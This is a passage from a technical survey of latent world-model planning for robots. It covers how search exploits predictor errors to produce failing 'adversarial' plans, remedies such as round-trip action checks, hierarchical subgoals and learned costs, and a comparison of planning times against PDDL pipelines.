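A latent planner returns the plan with the lowest predicted cost it has found. That cost can be low because the plan works, or because the model underestimates how badly the plan fails. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) calls a plan *adversarial* if the model predicts that it reaches the goal but it fails when carried out. The term comes from work on image classifiers. If a program keeps changing an image until a classifier labels it a cat with near certainty, the result can be a mosaic of coloured blocks rather than a recognisable cat. A planner changes actions in much the same way until the predictor's output matches the goal.

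### How a search finds the model's mistakes

Suppose a search compares ten good plans, each with a true cost of 1, and 1,000 bad plans, each with a true cost of 10. The model predicts the correct cost for every plan except ten of the bad ones, to which it assigns a cost of 0.5. Its predictions are correct for about 99% of the plans, but the ten plans with the lowest predicted costs are all bad. CEM would keep those ten and sample the next round near them. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes this as the main way long-range planning in a learned model fails, because the planning "actively searches for model errors".

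The errors matter more as the search goes on. In early rounds, the candidates differ so much in true cost that a small prediction error rarely changes their order. Later, the candidates are nearly equally good, and the errors determine which ones the search keeps. To measure this, Tian and colleagues ran 50 candidates from a single round in a simulator. The true difference in cost between two candidates was on average 85% of the predicted difference in round 10, but only 44% in round 20.

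Ordinary accuracy tests, which use recorded actions, don't reveal this problem. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* compared models trained from different random seeds and found almost no correlation between one-step prediction error on held-out recordings and success at control. Success did correlate with a score measured on the states that the planner's candidate plans reach.

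### Longer searches, worse plans

Tian and colleagues ran CEM on released world models for its usual 30 rounds of 300 action sequences. After each round, they ran CEM's current plan in the simulator from the same start. On Wall, where a dot must go through a door into another room, DINO-WM's plans solved 56% of 148 problems after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% when CEM ran for 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. LeWorldModel's success fell from a peak of 68% to 64% on Cube and from 80% to 77% on Two-Room.

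A planner's *adversarial rate* is the share of problems that the final plan fails but a plan from an earlier round solves. The table gives this rate for 13 combinations of model, task and planner. MPPI is a sampling method like CEM, but it averages all the candidates, giving lower-cost ones more weight. JEPA-WM is another released latent world model.

| Planner | Task | World model | Adversarial rate | Solved problems that the final plan fails |
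|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPPI | Wall | DINO-WM | 68% | 75 of 111 |
| CEM | Wall | DINO-WM | 52% | 64 of 122 |
| CEM | Reacher | LeWorldModel | 47% | 64 of 137 |
| MPPI | Wall | JEPA-WM | 32% | 35 of 110 |
| MPPI | Cube | LeWorldModel | 17% | 25 of 151 |
| CEM | Cube | LeWorldModel | 16% | 25 of 152 |
| CEM | Wall | JEPA-WM | 14% | 15 of 104 |
| CEM | Push-T | LeWorldModel | 8% | 15 of 178 |
| CEM | Two-Room | LeWorldModel | 7% | 12 of 165 |
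| MPPI | Two-Room | LeWorldModel | 7% | 13 of 185 |
| CEM | Push-T | JEPA-WM | 6% | 3 of 48 |
| CEM | Push-T | DINO-WM | 0% | 0 of 46 |
| CEM | PointMaze | DINO-WM | 0% | 0 of 50 |

Seven combinations lost 14% to 68% of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost at most 8%. The same model can be in both groups, as DINO-WM with CEM lost half of its solved problems on Wall and none on Push-T or PointMaze. Some of the losses may be near misses, because a problem counts as solved if any one of the 30 plans worked. But on all 82 problems from Wall and Cube where Tian and colleagues could compare the failing plan with the working one, the model predicted a lower cost for the failing plan.

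Most of the failures on Wall were traced to bad data. In the recorded images, the dot moves two units for each unit of action, but the position labels change by only one. The predictor learned both rates, and its error on held-out recordings looked normal. It therefore predicted that an action would change the dot's position by half the true distance, and the search chose actions that were too large. Fine-tuning the model on corrected positions raised the final plan's success rate from 39% to 82% and cut the adversarial rate from 52% to 5%. Wrong labels can't explain every case, though, because LeWorldModel learns from images and actions without position labels and still lost 16% of its solved problems on Cube.

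### Why the model can't flag its own bad plans

One safeguard is to clip every action to the range in the training data. On Wall, this lowered the adversarial rate from 52% to 37%. On Cube, the rate stayed at 16% because only 3% of the planned actions were outside that range. The Cube plans combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model predicted wrongly.

Another approach is to compute a score that can help detect a bad plan. Tian and colleagues took the problems that CEM had solved in some round and tested whether any score could separate later plans that still worked from those that no longer did. They measured each score by its AUROC, the probability that a random failing plan gets a more suspicious score than a random working one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect score gives 1.

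| Score | Wall | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Distance from the predicted end state to the nearest training example | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Best of several other novelty scores | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Better of two scores based on the size of the actions | 0.63 | 0.56 |

Novelty scores fail because the search has already selected plans whose predicted ending resembles the goal, and the goal is a normal scene. On Wall, all but one of the failing plans had predicted endings as close to the training data as a real image would be.

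Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CriticJEPA*, found that a model can be useless at ranking plans from its own search and still rank other plans fairly well. Their planner used gradient descent to improve the actions that steered a simulated four-legged robot through a maze. The true distance from the target fell from 25.3 to 23.0 over the first 10 updates but was 23.4 after 90, even though the predicted distance had kept falling. At 300 moments taken from these runs, they had the same model rank eight plans from each of three sources, and they determined the true order by carrying out every plan from the same simulator state.

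| Source of the eight plans | Correlation between predicted and true order | Model picks the best plan (chance: 12.5%) | True minus predicted distance, on average | True distance of the chosen plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own gradient search | −0.03 | 12.0% | 17.4 | 24.3 |
| Recordings that began in similar states | 0.41 | 27.0% | 1.9 | 30.1 |
| A network trained to propose plans for a given goal | 0.28 | 22.0% | 1.2 | 23.0 |

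The model ranked the recorded plans best, but none of them had been made for the current goal, and the plan it ranked first ended farthest from that goal. Liu and colleagues therefore have the network propose plans, improve each one with about five small gradient updates that include a penalty for straying from the proposal, and use the world model to choose among the results. In tests with one trained model, success in the maze rose from 84.0% to 94.7% with two updates, but was only 90.7% with twenty. On a version of the Cube task, one proposal per problem solved every problem without the world model choosing between plans. So some of the method's gains come from the proposals and not from the world model's ranking.

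### Reading the actions back

Unlike an image of a fake cat, a plan includes the actions that are supposed to produce the predicted states. Tian and colleagues use these actions in their *round-trip check*. They train a small network on real recordings to estimate the actions between two consecutive latent states. During the search, the network estimates the actions from the predicted states, and the search penalises a plan if these estimates differ from the planned actions.

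The models they tested predict one latent state for every block of five movements. Five small steps to the right and one large step followed by four pauses end in the same place, so two states can't reveal the individual movements. They do reveal the sum. On Two-Room, a network could estimate the sum almost perfectly, but its estimates of the single movements were no better than guessing the average. The check therefore compares sums, and the planner minimises

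*ĉ* + *λ* · (1/*H*) Σ ‖*g*(*ẑ*ₜ, *ẑ*ₜ₊₁) − *s*ₜ‖²

where *ĉ* is the predicted cost, *H* is the number of blocks, *g* is the small network, *s*ₜ is the sum of the planned movements in block *t*, and *λ* is the weight of the penalty.

A simplified version of the Wall error illustrates how this works. Suppose a robot at 0 must reach 2, and an action *a* really moves it by *a*, but the model predicts a move of only *a*/2. The lowest predicted cost is at *a* = 4, which takes the robot twice as far as it should go. The small network has learned from real recordings that a move of one unit takes one unit of action, so it reads *a*/2 back from the prediction. With *λ* = 1, the planner minimises

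(2 − *a*/2)² + (*a* − *a*/2)²

This equals 4 at *a* = 4 and reaches its minimum of 2 at *a* = 2, the correct action. The correction is exact only because of the weight chosen here. With *λ* = ½, the planner would choose *a* ≈ 2.7, which is still better than 4.

The check works if the bad plan's mismatch exceeds the good plan's by enough to outweigh the model's error in ranking the bad plan higher. The table compares the check with other remedies by how often the final plan succeeds without replanning.

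| Planner | Wall | Cube | Two-Room |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEM, 30 rounds | 39% | 64% | 77% |
| CEM, 60 rounds | 28% | 64% | 75% |
| CEM with clipped actions | 52% | 61% | 70% |
| CEM stopped at its best round | 56% | 68% | 80% |
| CEM with the round-trip check | 76% | 79% | 81% |

On Wall, penalising disagreement among five predictors gave 61% success. The round-trip check came close to the 82% of the model with corrected labels, and it worked without anyone knowing that the labels were wrong. The check helped most on Wall, where it raised the success of MPPI with JEPA-WM from 56% to 94%. It helped least on Reacher, where success rose from 37% to 41%, probably because the actions there are forces on the joints and their effects don't simply add up. On Wall, the adversarial rate was still 10% with the check. A search that minimises the penalty can also find plans on which the small network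 is wrong.

The check can lower success when the planner was already sound. It did so in five of the six combinations in the lower part of the first table, by between 1 and 15 percentage points, with the largest drop from 67% to 52% on Push-T with JEPA-WM. Tian and colleagues advise against using the check on such planners, and suggest measuring the adversarial rate on about 50 problems to find out which planners need it. That is easy in a simulator, but on a real robot it would mean carrying out 30 plans for each problem and resetting the scene every time.

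*Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* gives a Push-T example in which CEM reduced the latent cost to 4.40, below the 4.75 of an expert's actions, while its largest action grew to 2.32 times the expert's. As a check, the paper's method trains a decoder to estimate physical quantities from a latent state, and the predicted end state must match the goal in these quantities as well as in latent space. Average success over four tasks rose from 77.5% to 94.8%. The new planner also starts from the suggestions of a network trained on recordings and uses a different search, so the gain can't be attributed to the decoder alone. The decoder uses the same predicted state as the latent cost, so if the predictor is wrong about where the block ends up, both can be wrong.

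### Retraining on the planner's own actions

Another remedy is to correct the model's errors on the plans that the planner produces. Parthasarathy, Kalra and colleagues (2025) tried this with DINO-WM in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*. They used a gradient planner to plan from the start of a recording to its end, carried out the planned actions in a simulator, and trained the predictor on what happened.

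They compared this with *adversarial training*, which needs no simulator. For each recorded transition, it shifts the latent state and the action slightly in the direction that most increases the prediction error, then trains the predictor to return the correct next state anyway. The table gives success rates with replanning over 50 trials, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

| Task | Planner | Original model | Trained on the planner's trajectories | Adversarial training |
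|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | gradient | 76% | 76% | 92% |
| Push-T | CEM | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| PointMaze | gradient | 68% | 88% | 94% |
| PointMaze | CEM | 90% | 96% | 98% |
| Wall | gradient | 80% | 80% | 94% |
| Wall | CEM | 82% | 90% | 94% |

Training on the planner's trajectories helped the gradient planner only on PointMaze. On Push-T, the original model made larger errors on planned trajectories than on the experts' recordings. Retraining removed that gap, as intended, but success stayed at 76%. Parthasarathy and colleagues suspect that gradient planners also get stuck because the predicted cost changes erratically as the actions change, and adversarial training makes it smoother. Timor and colleagues warned, though, that a smoother predictor may also be less accurate.

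When CEM had to succeed with a single plan on Wall, the order was reversed. Parthasarathy and colleagues measured success rates of 32% for the original model, 54% after training on the planner's trajectories and 30% after adversarial training. They couldn't reproduce the 74% reported in the original DINO-WM paper. Their 32%, from a 30-round search, is close to the 39% that Tian and colleagues later measured with the same number of rounds.

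*Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (2026) trains the model to compare the recorded action in each transition with actions the robot could have taken instead. This improved planning with LeWorldModel and reduced the real error of the plans.

### When the encoder leaves something out

A planner can also be wrong because the latent state omits a fact the task depends on. If the goal is to open a door, and the latent state is the same whether the door is open or closed, the predicted cost is zero before the robot has done anything.

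Zhu, Penachio and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models*, produced this failure in a small simulation. One ball bounces on its own. The planner controls a second ball, which moves only when pushed, and must bring it to a target without a collision. They trained LeWorldModel on this scene and compared distances in latent space with distances between ball positions. The correlation was 0.40 for the free ball but −0.0008 for the controlled ball, so latent distance did not track the position of the ball that the planner had to move. Planning four steps ahead succeeded in 1.1% of trials.

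They call this *physical representation laziness*. SIGReg requires only that the latent states be spread out, and the free ball's position was enough to spread them, so the encoder did not collapse. But nothing in the training objective required the latent states to represent the controlled ball too.

Their remedy is an extra network that must recover the positions and sizes of the important objects from the latent state during training. It raised success from 1.1% to 92.4%, and from 1.9% to 67.2% with six free balls. On four standard tasks, where LeWorldModel already did fairly well, the gains were only 2 to 5 percentage points. The method also loses part of the appeal of latent models, because somebody has to list the objects that matter, much as the author of a PDDL file must choose predicates. In these tests, the simulator supplied the positions.

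*Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (Strohm, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar failure in a pushing task with several small objects. A LeWorldModel that solved 98% of Push-T problems succeeded in 3 of 1,200 trials on this task. A probe trained to find the pusher from the latent state was off by 163 pixels, about the same error as always guessing the average position. The predicted cost hardly varied between action sequences, with a standard deviation of 0.1% of the mean, so it gave CEM no useful basis for choosing among them.

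The likely cause is that the robot's actions changed very little of the image. Random actions changed 0.37% of the image per step, compared with 0.64% on Push-T, so an encoder could ignore the pusher and the objects and still predict well. Doubling the size of the objects didn't help, because the pusher still rarely moved them. Making the objects lighter and the pusher larger and faster raised the share of the image that changed to 1.65%, and the unmodified model then succeeded in 53% of trials.

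Strohm and colleagues improved the model by training it to recover each action from consecutive latent states, as Delta-JEPA does. Average success rose from 0.3% to 35%. Success was 99% when the robot only had to move to a place, 16% on the harder pushing tasks, and zero on the hardest. The gain disappeared when they shuffled the actions among the training examples, so it came from the information about actions. A frozen DINOv2 encoder reached 5% without the extra training and 16% with it.

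They also offer a quick test, requiring no robot, that measures how much the predicted next state varies across random actions, relative to how far it moves. Of their 28 model configurations, every one that scored below 0.05 failed at planning. Above that, success ranged from 1% to 83%, so a score above 0.05 doesn't show that a model can plan. *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (2026) goes further by aligning latent states with measured physical quantities, which consistently worked better on four tasks than recovering the actions alone.

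### Does replanning solve the problem?

Robots usually replan, so a single bad plan may waste only a little time. This is largely true on Wall. In Parthasarathy and colleagues' experiments, CEM's success there rose from 32% with one plan to 82% with replanning. Tian and colleagues got 88% with replanning and 89% when they added the round-trip check, though the check improved the first plan more, raising the share of problems it solved from 54% to 66%. The standard test for Wall also doesn't show the effect of a longer search, because it stops each search after 10 rounds, before the plans get worse.

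On Cube, replanning helped much less. With two plans, CEM succeeded 70% of the time without the check and 81% with it. A single plan with the check reached 79%, more than two plans without it. On Two-Room, the check raised success with replanning only from 85% to 87%.

Replanning uses the same predictor, so it can repeat the same kind of mistake. The maze robot of Liu and colleagues replanned throughout each attempt, but gradient search still solved only 67.6% of the tasks, compared with 89.1% for their own method with the same world models. When they ran the gradient planner three times with one of these models, each run solved between 68% and 80% of 50 tasks, but 46 of the tasks were solved at least once. Most failures therefore depended on the search's random starting points, not on whether the model could handle the task.

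Replanning from a new image doesn't help if the encoder drops the same information again. In the pushing task of Strohm and colleagues, the unrepaired model failed in nearly every trial even though the robot replanned every five movements. The robot also can't undo every mistake. In one of Tian and colleagues' examples, the arm drops the cube far from its target, and a real cube might roll out of reach.

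## Can latent planners handle long tasks with ordered steps?

Latent planners do well when every few movements make the scene look more like the goal image. They do badly when the robot first has to take steps that don't make it look more like the goal, even if every prediction is exact.

### How a planner gets stuck with a perfect model

Suppose the goal image of the two-room task shows the robot and the box in room B. For simplicity, let the distance from the goal be 1 for the robot until it is in B, plus 1 for the box until it is on the floor of B. The distance starts at 2, and neither opening the door nor picking up the box reduces it, so a planner that looks one action ahead measures no progress from either action.

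A planner that looks two actions ahead has the robot open the door and walk into B without the box, because this lowers the distance to 1. To finish, the robot must then go back, pick up the box, return and put it down, with distances of 2, 2, 1 and 0. No state within two actions is closer than the current one, so the robot never leaves B. If the distance also counts the door, which is open in the goal image, as a third item, a planner that looks one action ahead will open the door but then send the robot into B without the box.

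He, Hu and colleagues (2026) prove the general result in *Recursive Self-Models for Efficient and Long-Horizon JEPA Planning*. Suppose a planner has a perfect model, a finite number of states and an exact search, and always moves to the state within *H* steps that is closest to the goal. It reaches the goal if and only if it never enters a non-goal state from which no state within *H* steps is closer. If it enters such a state, it never leaves. Otherwise, every move reduces its distance to the goal, and it must eventually arrive because there are finitely many states.

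The latent distances in released models have a similar weakness. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) tested released models by having them rank fixed sets of scripted action sequences. On Push-T, where the robot often has to go around the block before pushing it, the models ranked the best sequence first in 2.4% of 618 cases, below the 5.8% expected by chance. Measuring the distance from the real outcomes instead of the predicted ones raised this to 20.7%, so both the predictor and the distance contributed to the errors. On two navigation tasks, the models ranked the best sequence first 32% and 51% of the time, compared with 8% and 10% by chance.

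### Why looking further ahead is hard

A planner that looks four actions ahead solves the two-room task, but a robot arm needs many small movements for each of these actions. In tests by Alrasheed and colleagues, an expert typically needed about 33 control steps per task. Even if the arm had only ten possible movements per step, there would be 100,000 sequences of five steps and 10³³ sequences of 33 steps.

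CEM can narrow this search when sequences that get partway to the goal have a lower cost. If the first half of a plan doesn't lower the cost, CEM has no cost signal to guide its sampling until one sample happens to contain the whole detour.

The V-JEPA 2 paper gives two reasons why long plans are difficult for V-JEPA 2-AC: prediction errors accumulate, and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with the length of the plan. It adds that picking up and placing an object without intermediate goal images requires long plans.

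Alrasheed and colleagues tried several ways to extend the planner's range. A predictor 81 times larger didn't help. A planner that planned five steps ahead and replanned after every step succeeded in 30% of episodes. Planning 30 steps ahead raised this to 47% with the same amount of computation and 52% with six times as much. The five-step planner reached 76% when the target for each new plan was the image five steps ahead in an expert's run of the same episode.

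A symbolic planner gets the order of steps from each action's preconditions. Putting the box down in B requires the robot to be in B holding the box, walking to B requires an open door, and opening the door requires an empty gripper. The heuristic *h*ᵐᵃˣ, which estimates the remaining steps, falls from 3 to 2 when the robot opens the door, and rises back to 3 if the robot then walks into B without the box. A misleading heuristic would only slow the search. Classical planners and language models both find plans with hundreds of actions.

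### Learning how many steps remain

One remedy is to replace the latent distance with an estimate of the steps left. Bai and Xiong (2026), in *Progress-JEPA*, keep LeWorldModel's encoder and predictor and learn a cost from the order of frames in recordings. If frame *j* comes after frame *i* in the same recording, training pushes the cost of getting from *i* to *j* towards *j* − *i*. For frames from different recordings, it pushes the cost above a fixed minimum. The cost of getting from latent state *z* to goal *g* is

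*d*(*z*, *g*) = ‖*p*(*z*) − *p*(*g*)‖ + maxₖ max(0, *q*ₖ(*z*) − *q*ₖ(*g*))

where *p* and *q* are learned functions. The first term is the same in both directions, but the second need not be. The two-room task needs this because the robot can open the door in one action but can never close it. In recordings where the robot opens the door and then fetches the box, the frames with an open door are closer to the end, so opening the door would lower the learned cost.

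The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over ten planning runs of 50 episodes.

| Task | LeWorldModel, latent distance | Progress-JEPA, latent distance | Progress-JEPA, learned cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-Room | 97.4 | 99.0 | 100.0 |
| Reacher | 96.0 | 95.0 | 97.0 |
| Push-T | 83.6 | 86.0 | 69.0 |
| Cube | 68.0 | 82.2 | below 82.2 |

The learned cost helped slightly with navigation and reaching, but did much worse than latent distance on Push-T, mostly after the robot had touched the block. The extra training still improved planning with latent distance on Push-T and Cube. The number of steps in a recording is only an upper limit on the number needed. If the recorded robot wandered around before opening the door, the cost would include those extra steps.

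Destrade, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Guided Action Planning with JEPA World Models*, try to estimate the shortest route instead by training the encoder so that the distance between two latent states approximates the discounted number of steps between them. For each recorded transition from *s* to *s*′, the distance from *s* to the goal should be one more than *γ* times the distance from *s*′, where *γ* is slightly below 1. The loss weights transitions unequally so that the estimate follows the best recorded continuations rather than the average ones.

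The best version, which lets the distance from one state to another differ from the distance back, succeeded in 71% of trials in a room divided by a wall, compared with 55% for a standard JEPA. With larger movements, it succeeded in 96% of trials and the standard JEPA in 89%. In a maze, the success rates were 63% and 54%.

Destrade and colleagues expect the estimates to be poor for distant goals. Training includes few examples of them, and discounting means that each step towards them barely changes the ideal estimate. With *γ* = 0.95, going from 10 steps away to 9 changes it by 0.63, but going from 100 to 99 changes it by only 0.006, which small errors in the network can easily hide.

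### Predicting many steps at once

Another remedy targets accumulating errors. *Parallel Predictive World Models for Accurate and Efficient Long-Horizon Planning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a predictor that takes a sequence of actions and returns all the resulting latent states in one pass. Each state depends only on the actions before it, and the predictor never receives its own finished predictions as input within that pass.

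Feng and colleagues built this on LeWorldModel's frozen encoder and had the robot carry out plans of 50 movements without looking again.

| Task | Prediction error, LeWorldModel | Prediction error, new predictor | Success, LeWorldModel | Success, new predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 0.027 | 0.001 | 77% | 97% |
| Two-Room | 0.271 | 0.116 | 50% | 55% |
| Cube | 0.046 | 0.027 | 35% | 46% |
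| Push-T | 0.185 | 0.095 | 35% | 38% |

On Push-T the error halved, but success rose by only about two percentage points, probably because the planner still scored plans by their distance from the goal.

### Planning through subgoals

A hierarchical planner first chooses subgoals, which are intermediate states, and then searches for movements that reach the next one. HWM, the system in *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), has two predictors that share one encoder. The lower one predicts the effect of single movements. The upper one predicts the effect of a *macro-action*, which is a series of movements that another network has compressed into a few numbers. HWM uses CEM to search for macro-actions that lead to the goal, and the lower planner's target is the state predicted after the first one. HWM replans at both levels as new images arrive.

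On a real arm given a single goal image, HWM picked up and placed a cup in 70% of 50 trials and a box in 60%. V-JEPA 2-AC failed every trial of both tasks, although the same kind of planner had done well when people supplied the intermediate images. On drawer tasks, HWM succeeded in 70% of trials and V-JEPA 2-AC in 30%. On Push-T, HWM's advantage over DINO-WM grew with the distance to the goal. At 25 steps, HWM's success rate was 89% and DINO-WM's was 84%, while at 75 steps the rates were 61% and 17%. Many of HWM's failures on the real arm were near misses, probably because the upper level's subgoals leave out details that the lower planner needs.

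*H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) gives each level its own latent space. In a simulated maze, the higher levels kept the position of a four-legged robot but lost most of the detail about its legs, which move too quickly to predict far ahead. Three levels raised success from 18% to 73%. Measuring distance in the top level's space without planning through subgoals gave only 22%, so the subgoals mattered too. On Push-T, three levels did worse than two, probably because the recordings were too short to train the third. Zhang and colleagues tested the method on recordings of real robots but did not use it to control one.

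The main difficulty is choosing subgoals that the lower planner can reach. He et al. cite a test with LeWorldModel on Push-T goals 50 steps away. Planning without subgoals succeeded in 52.7% of trials, and adding an upper level to choose subgoals reduced this to 38.7%. When the subgoals came from real future states, success rose to 73.3%. The lower planner could therefore follow good subgoals, but the upper level chose poor ones.

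### Predicting where the lower planner will end up

In RS-JEPA, the system of He and colleagues, the upper level therefore predicts where the lower planner will end up for a given subgoal. They call this predictor a *self-model*. Suppose the upper level evaluates the subgoal "robot in B with the box" while the door is closed. HWM's upper predictor might return a state in B. A well-trained self-model would predict that the robot stops at the door, so the plan would score badly. With "door open" as the first subgoal, the predicted path would lead into B.

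Several levels use the same self-model, and each plans up to three subgoals for the level below. The self-model first trains on demonstrations, which always reach their final state, so it initially predicts that the lower planner will reach any subgoal. He et al. prove that such a self-model adds nothing, because the score then depends only on the last subgoal. The best choice is therefore the goal itself, which each level passes down unchanged.

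The self-model has to learn from practice. After each attempt, the system records the starting state, the subgoal and the state the robot reached. It also stores a second copy of the record with the reached state as the subgoal, because the planner is known to be able to reach that state. It then retrains the self-model, but not the encoder or the lower predictor.

He and colleagues tested the method on a real arm with six tasks, each with 20 trials from four starting arrangements. In "blocked drawer", the robot must move a cup before opening the drawer. In "object in drawer", it must open the drawer before taking out a cube. "Rings on peg" requires two rings in a fixed order. Before "peg insertion", they halved the largest movement the arm could make and gave every method two more rounds of practice. Metro-WM is a competing planner that picks its subgoals from real recorded images.

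| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | HWM | H-JEPA | Metro-WM | RS-JEPA before practice | RS-JEPA after practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack cups | 13 | 14 | 14 | 15 | 13 | 14 |
| Blocked drawer | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 3 | 12 |
| Object in drawer | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 9 |
| Clean table | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 8 |
| Rings on peg | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 10 |
| Peg insertion | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 11 |
| Total (120) | 24 | 30 | 36 | 43 | 26 | 64 |

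When a cup blocked the drawer, HWM pulled the drawer against it, while RS-JEPA moved the cup aside first. RS-JEPA gained nothing on stacking cups, a short task that needs no detour. Before practice, RS-JEPA did about as well as V-JEPA 2-AC, as the proof predicts.

After 180 demonstrations by people, the practice took 360 attempts on the robot, and someone had to reset the scene each time. The other methods used the same number of attempts to retrain their models, so the extra data alone doesn't explain the gain. Some gaps, such as 12 against 7 on the blocked drawer, could still be due to chance. Even after practice, RS-JEPA failed nearly half the trials.

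In simulation, where practice is easier, the system made about 10,000 attempts per group of tasks. On LIBERO-Long, a set of ten long household tasks, it succeeded 50.7% of the time, compared with 37.2% for Metro-WM and 11.6% for V-JEPA 2-AC. Replacing the self-model with an upper predictor like HWM's reduced success to 27.4%. Training on imagined outcomes instead of real ones reduced it to 31.3%, because the lower predictor predicted better outcomes than the actions chosen by the search actually produced. Subgoals from demonstrations gave 61.2%, so a better way of choosing subgoals could still add about ten points.

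### No proof that a subgoal is reachable

HWM and H-JEPA give the lower planner a predicted latent state as its target. Neither checks that the robot can reach that state or that any real scene has that encoding. Metro-WM's subgoals are real scenes, but the robot may not be able to reach them from where it is.

He and colleagues prove that with *K* upper levels, *M* subgoals per plan and a lower planner that looks *H* steps ahead, their planner reaches every goal within *H* × *M*ᴷ steps. The proof assumes deterministic actions, a perfect world model, exact search and a correct self-model. In simulation, with *M* = 3, each level multiplied the distance at which the planner still succeeded half the time by about 1.9, less than the factor of 3 in the formula.

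Outcomes vary, so the self-model predicts the median of each number in the latent state where the robot ends up. If a correct self-model predicts a state far from the subgoal, the lower planner reaches that subgoal at most half the time. But a prediction that matches the subgoal doesn't guarantee that the robot can reach it. Suppose a latent state has three numbers, and the robot always gets exactly one of them badly wrong, each equally often. Each number is right two times out of three, so the self-model predicts exactly the subgoal, even though the robot never reaches it. In a classical planner's model, by contrast, every state along a plan is reachable.

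## How long does each approach take to produce a plan?

A PDDL pipeline spends most of its time before the search begins, while a language model writes and repairs the files. A planner then searches the files, and VAL checks the plan. A latent planner needs no files, but it searches again every time the robot replans. Its planning time for a whole task is roughly

time = *P* × *R* × *N* × *H* × *t*

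where *P* is the number of plans it makes during the task, *R* the rounds of sampling per plan, *N* the candidates per round, *H* the prediction steps per candidate, and *t* the average time for one prediction.

Researchers measured these times on hardware ranging from a laptop to a data-centre GPU, so a twofold or threefold difference between papers means little.

### Writing and repairing the files

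Laule and colleagues counted tokens instead of seconds. With DeepSeek v4 Flash, their system PDDLCoder read about 173,000 tokens per problem and wrote about 33,000. It reads so many because each call to the model includes the files, error messages and plans from earlier calls. The times in the last column below are based on an assumed writing speed of 100 tokens per second and leave out reading, which is much faster.

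| System | Tokens read | Tokens written | Writing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct planning with step-by-step reasoning | 2,500 | 7,400 | 74 s |
| Direct planning with self-correction | 13,500 | 22,800 | 228 s |
| PDDLCoder without its plan critic | 74,900 | 15,100 | 151 s |
| PDDLCoder | 173,000 | 32,800 | 328 s |
| NL2Plan | 149,700 | 44,000 | 440 s |
| PDDLCoder's tools in a fixed order | 39,300 | 57,200 | 572 s |
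| Method of Yu and colleagues, adapted | 83,300 | 123,100 | 1,231 s |

The critic more than doubles the amount of text PDDLCoder reads and writes, but far more plans fail without it. The fixed-order version writes more than PDDLCoder because it regenerates a whole file for each change instead of editing a few lines. The time given for the method of Yu and colleagues is longer than it would be in practice, because a provider can generate its candidate files in parallel.

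Results vary widely around these averages. For PDDLCoder, the standard deviation of the tokens read is 235,000, more than the mean. The system stops after 50 steps, and weak models often use them all. GLM 4.7 Flash read 763,000 tokens per problem and solved one problem in 106. It often failed because it kept trying the same invalid edit.

Rosa and colleagues measured time in seconds, but they don't name the hardware, and their models wrote only the problem file. The times below run from the first draft to the last check, including the planner and up to two repairs. The prompt contained one worked example.

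| Problems | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks, grippers and floor tiles (Planetarium) | 20 s | 17 s | 81 s |
| The same three domains (AutoPlanBench) | 40 s | 64 s | 368 s |
| Depots, logistics and satellites | 16 s | 15 s | 40 s |
| PDDL 2.1 | 27 s | 20 s | 52 s |

The averages exclude problems that timed out. In the second row, four of GPT-4.1-mini's 60 problems and three of GPT-5.5's timed out, but none of Opus's did, so a few very long runs may explain part of Opus's 368-second average.

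### Searching and validating

Search can take from a fraction of a second to longer than is practical. PDDLCoder runs Fast Downward with a setting that stops at the first plan it finds, and limits each search to one minute and 4 GB of memory. When it used DeepSeek, the language model ran on a remote service and the rest of the system ran on a laptop.

Murray and colleagues gave Fast Downward up to 30 minutes per task and had it keep looking for better plans after the first. They compared it with their own system, GenePlan, in which GPT-4o writes a Python program that produces plans for a whole domain. GenePlan takes 645 seconds on average to develop a program, which then takes 0.49 seconds per task. The table gives averages over 30 tasks per domain. Murray and colleagues don't state the hardware alongside these times.

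| Domain | Fast Downward, per task | Developing the program | Program, per task | Tasks before the program saves time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading goods | 394 s | 654 s | 0.15 s | 2 |
| Delivering newspapers | 217 s | 396 s | 0.10 s | 2 |
| Ferrying cars | 111 s | 611 s | 0.19 s | 6 |
| Carrying balls | 88 s | 746 s | 0.49 s | 9 |
| Running lifts | 49 s | 704 s | 0.20 s | 15 |
| Organising research | 32 s | 934 s | 0.75 s | 31 |
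| Packing by weight | 10 s | 461 s | 1.15 s | 52 |
| Hiking | 2.7 s | 657 s | 0.88 s | 355 |

The last column is the development time divided by the seconds saved per task, rounded up. The program would probably need more tasks to make up its development time when compared with a planner that stops at its first plan, as in PDDLCoder.

With GPT-4o, GenePlan's programs cost an average of $1.82 per domain. At the same prices ($2.50 per million tokens read and $10 per million written), PDDLCoder's tokens would cost about 76 cents per problem, and those for direct planning with step-by-step reasoning about 8 cents. With GPT-4o mini, GenePlan cost only 10 cents per domain but produced worse programs. For the lifts, it ran for 17 hours without producing a working program. Some domains may have no simple strategy for a program to follow. On Sokoban, where one wrong push can make the goal unreachable,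 GPT-4o's program solved no tasks, while Fast Downward solved most.

Validation adds almost nothing to the planning time. VAL executes each action in the plan once, so checking the longest plan in the PDDLCoder tests, which has 557 steps, takes only a few thousand look-ups.

### Spreading the cost over many problems

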